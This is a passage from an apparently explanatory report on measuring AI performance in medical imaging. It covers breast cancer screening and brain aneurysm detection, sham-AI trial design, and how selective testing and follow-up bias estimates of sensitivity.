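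Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists who knew about the later diagnoses saw signs of cancer in only 31.1% of cases. Newer software may not change this much. Compared with the version of Transpara used in MASAI, a later version gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%), but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%).

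A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Brain aneurysms

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a test of Aidoc's software on 3,856 brain scans at Northwell Health, an American hospital system. The software found aneurysms in 55 cases where radiologists had reported none, which would raise the number detected by 39%. Its sensitivity was 84.6%, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists, but a smaller share of its positive calls was correct (78.2%, against 92.7% for the radiologists).

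The radiologists never saw the AI's output, although the headline of that article states that AI helps radiologists detect more aneurysms. The 39% is what they could have gained by accepting every correct call from the AI. Judging by the figures, the AI also raised about 46 false alarms, which radiologists would have had to recognise and reject.

The gain can disappear when radiologists do see such advice. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a model with 74% sensitivity did not significantly improve the sensitivity of junior or senior readers, and it made both slower. A 2024 study of AI alerts for bleeding in the brain also found no improvement in radiologists' accuracy or reporting times, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*. The radiologists in that study were already more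 accurate than the AI.

A clinical trial could give some radiologists a fake AI system to separate the effect of good advice from the effect of merely having AI on the screen. Researchers first had to check that the fake was safe, so *Development and validation of a sham AI model* tested one that finds almost no aneurysms but raises about as many false alarms as a real system. After seeing its suggestions, radiologists reversed 44 of the 823 readings in which they had correctly found an aneurysm and corrected seven of the 577 in which they had missed one, so their sensitivity fell by 2.6 percentage points. This loss is much smaller than the one Taib and colleagues found when software missed cancers on mammograms, perhaps because radiologists can be surer of an aneurysm than of a cancer once they have seen it.

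### Patients nobody investigates

The selective labels problem is worse in everyday practice than in most experiments, because researchers depend on whatever tests doctors ordered. The Northwell figures are consistent with a total of 195 aneurysm cases, 140 that radiologists reported and the 55 that only the AI found. An aneurysm that both missed would therefore have counted as a healthy scan, so both sensitivities are probably too high. A 2025 conference study of 11,694 scans, described in AuntMinnie's *AANS*, has the same weakness. Reviewers confirmed 524 aneurysm cases among the 1,206 scans that the radiologist or the software had flagged, which leaves more than 10,000 scans that neither had flagged.

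AI advice can also change which patients get tested. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that prompts extra CT scans, and these reveal ten lung cancers. Similar patients in earlier years had no CT, so the records list them as healthy. Cancer would then appear to have become more common, and the radiologists' earlier sensitivity would look better than it was. A randomised trial with the same follow-up for both groups, like MASAI, largely avoids this problem, although cancers that stay undetected throughout the trial would still not be counted.

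Long follow-up can also reveal when readers were wrong to overrule the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centres whose later health was on record. Researchers replaced the second human reader with an AI, and 22 readers settled the disputed cases. These readers correctly dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers appeared before or at the next screening, decisions that would have looked correct without the follow-up.

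Another way to find missed disease is to test people whom doctors have already cleared. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women with negative mammograms but a high AI risk score had an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among similar women without the MRI. Evidently, many of these women had cancer but would have been recorded as correct negatives in ordinary screening. Since all of them had high AI scores, the trial provides little information about cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed.
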